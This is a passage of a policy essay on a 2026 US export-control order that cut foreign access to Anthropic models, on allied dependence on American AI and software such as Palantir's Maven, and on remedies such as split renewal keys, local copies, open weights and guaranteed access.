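Both are open to objection. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The military-intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a British civil servant and a Russian spy. The department also treated remote access as an export, which it had not done in its earlier published opinions. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for fearing military-intelligence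 use, but found no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement because of that fear. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, also described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Anthropic complied but objected to the process. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair statutory procedure based on technical facts, and that this order did not meet that standard. It also argued that no company could release a new model if one narrow bypass were enough to recall it. The government could answer that an attacker using a model that finds unknown flaws can do a lot of damage before a fair procedure is complete. That argument would justify a short emergency suspension better than an order with no end date.

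The department relaxed the order on 26 June with a second letter. For Mythos 5 only, the letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the organisations it could now supply were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later the department ended the controls on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The order had lasted 18 days. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* says the government and the company had agreed on guardrails.

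Legion LegalTech, a customer in California that makes software for lawyers, had sued in the meantime, after its developers in Canada immediately lost access. In its complaint, filed on 23 June, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Its chief executive told Business Standard, in *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, that he feared the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped the case after the order ended. No court in that case decided whether the department had the power it claimed, so the department could try the same approach again.

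Allied governments lost access to the two models along with everyone else, but it is unclear which ministries or armed forces had been using them. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and under the order its British staff would have needed an American licence to continue testing. The published accounts of the order mention no interrupted allied military operation and no protest from an allied government. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, presented the order as protecting allies, listing "international partners and allies" among those whose security came first.

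The damage to allied forces may have been small because the models were new and older ones still worked. But Greenberg Traurig warned that some business tools switch automatically to the newest model, so a defence ministry with such a tool could have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it. NATO's Mistral and Llama models would have been unaffected if NATO runs its own copies, as its programme director's description suggests.

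### Palantir in Europe and Claude in Australia

Even without such an order, an ally may have nobody else to buy from. A top NATO commander told Politico that Europe had no real alternative to Palantir's Maven software, according to The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. NATO says it runs the software on its own servers and controls the updates, which suggests Palantir could not switch it off overnight. But Palantir could stop improving it, withdraw its engineers or decline to renew the licence, and NATO would then have to replace a system that thousands of its staff use.

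France and Germany have started to look for a substitute. President Macron and Chancellor Merz said in a joint declaration that they would examine a "European sovereign digital backbone" for data, AI and cloud services. Their starting point is Arcadia, a French command system that uses AI, together with unspecified German products. France had already tested Arcadia in a NATO exercise. AFCEA quoted General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, questioning whether to adopt Maven "blindly".

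A buyer that promises to examine an alternative can still take a long time to switch. France's domestic intelligence service, for example, renewed its contract with Palantir and announced six months later, in June 2026, that it would replace the software with ArgonOS from the French company ChapsVision. Germany's domestic intelligence service has also chosen ChapsVision. These are intelligence agencies' systems, though, so the choices don't show that ArgonOS could run a NATO headquarters.

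The French research institute Ifri (2026) argues that military advantage now depends on collecting, combining and processing data as well as on building aircraft and tanks. On that view, Europe could build all its own tanks and still rely on an American company to process the data commanders use to decide where to send them.

The debate in Australia has been mainly about where the models run. In early September 2026 Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, visited San Francisco and said he wanted Anthropic to find a "second home" in Australia, citing the country's stability, infrastructure and Five Eyes membership. He spoke two months after the June order ended, but the published reports do not show that the order prompted his proposal.

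Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* doubts that hosting a model in Australia would give Canberra control of it. A defence application might combine an American model, secret Australian data, local servers and regular updates from Anthropic, but the model would still be subject mainly to American law. The June order supports this, because it applied to foreign persons wherever they were. Even if Anthropic had been running Fable 5 in Sydney, an Australian user would have needed the same licence.

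The article compares the problem with the F-35, a fighter whose software needs regular reprogramming. Australia and Britain own their aircraft but still had to set up a laboratory in the United States to produce the data the aircraft need for missions. AI makes the problem worse because companies replace their models quickly. Australia could negotiate perfect access to a model and find six months later that its maker had moved on to a successor.

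Australia marks some intelligence AUSTEO, "Australian Eyes Only", to keep it from other countries. If engineers fine-tune an American model on years of AUSTEO reports, the reports keep their marking, but nobody has settled who controls what the model learned from them. Anthropic's earlier agreement with the Pentagon provided for prototypes fine-tuned on American defence data, so a similar arrangement with Australia is a realistic possibility. Before training starts, the Australian government and the company would need to agree whether the new weights are Australian secrets and whether the company may keep a copy.

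### Can a control stop misuse without cutting off an ally?

Allies who fear dependence sometimes argue that any control strong enough to stop misuse can also cut them off. This is true of hosted access, because the host stops a misuser by closing an account and can close an ally's account in the same way. The host may also cut off an ally unintentionally. The June order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart quickly enough.

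Some controls limit how an exported model can be copied or used without giving the supplier a way to withdraw it. A case that erases its key when someone opens it can stop an enemy from extracting the weights, but it doesn't let the supplier disable the model remotely. A model key locked to 300 Australian drones can prevent Australia from running the file on a 301st machine, but if the key has no expiry date, the original 300 will continue to work even if Washington wants them to stop. A refusal trained into the weights also works without any contact with the supplier.

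But these controls stop only what the supplier foresaw, so they would not help if Australia used the same drones in a way nobody had thought to forbid. To stop that, someone must be able to assess the situation after delivery and intervene. Whoever has that power could also use it for a bad reason or by mistake. Controls that depend on a later decision therefore carry this risk, which allies can reduce by dividing the decision among several parties.

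The AUKUS partners could share control of an exported classifier by splitting its renewal key. Suppose the classifier stops after 30 days unless its protected hardware receives a secret number, and the partners want any two of them to be able to supply it. They choose a secret, say 7, and draw the line y = 7 + 3x, which starts at the secret and rises by a randomly chosen amount, here 3, at each step. The United States gets the point at x = 1, where y is 10. Britain gets the point at x = 2, where y is 13, and Australia gets the point at x = 3, where y is 16. Any two partners can reconstruct the line and find where it starts. One partner alone cannot, because lines through a single point can start anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a special arithmetic, but the principle is the same.

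If the United States then refused to renew the Australian classifier, Australia and Britain could renew it together. But the United States could no longer stop Australian misuse without Britain's agreement. The hardware must also hide the secret after each use, or Australia could save it and renew the model alone. No public account of AUKUS describes such an arrangement.

### National models, local copies, open weights and guaranteed access

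An ally can also try to need the supplier less. Each remedy takes a different kind of control from the supplier.

| Remedy | What the ally can still use after a refusal | What the supplier gives up |
|---|---|---|
| National model | Its own model and later versions | Any direct say over the model |
| Locally held copy | The version it already has | The power to close access, and most of its view of how the ally uses the model |
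| Open weights | Any version it has downloaded, from any supplier | Control over who holds the model, everywhere |
| Guaranteed access | Whatever the promise covers, if the supplier keeps it | The freedom to refuse at short notice |

A national model is much more practical for some tasks than for others. The sonar model in the earlier example took 3 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. One chip that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second could finish in 50 minutes, so Australia's main difficulty would be collecting and labelling enough recordings. A general model trained with 10²⁶ operations would keep 10,000 such chips busy for more than three years. Few allies could afford to repeat that training for every new generation, and they would probably buy the chips from an American company, under American export law. A British or Australian national model could also make the two countries' results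 less compatible.

An ally with a local copy of a model can keep using it if the supplier closes its account, but the copy becomes outdated. If open models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, Australia could replace a frozen copy of a general model with an equally good download four to six months after a cut-off. A copy of the sonar classifier would stay useful for longer, because nobody will publish a better one. The supplier therefore gives up little by letting an ally hold an ageing general model, but a great deal by letting it hold the classifier.

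Open weights give the ally the most freedom, since it can download a model without asking anyone and adapt it to its needs. But the supplier can't stop anyone else from doing the same, so a model trained on secret recordings can't be shared this way. The ally also has no claim to the next version, which the supplier can keep closed. An ally that relies on open models therefore depends on at least one good supplier continuing to release them.

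Suppliers will find guaranteed access the easiest to accept because it leaves the weights and logs with them. But a promise from Anthropic alone would not have helped an Australian ministry in June, because the company had to obey an order from its own government. Washington would have to promise too, for example by exempting named allied agencies from any such order in advance. It showed on 26 June that it can write an exemption, but the exempted organisations that Anthropic described were American.

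A guarantee could also set a notice period. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products, while Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 the same evening. Even 30 days would let an ally test a replacement. But an ally that was misusing the model could continue for those 30 days, so the supplier would want an exception for emergencies. The guarantee would protect the ally much less if the supplier alone decided what counts as an emergency.

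For now, allies can at least find out what they depend on. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to list every tool that could call one of the suspended models, directly or indirectly, and to prepare to reroute the work. A defence ministry could also switch off its main model for a day during an exercise to learn which tasks an older or open model can take over and which ones stop.
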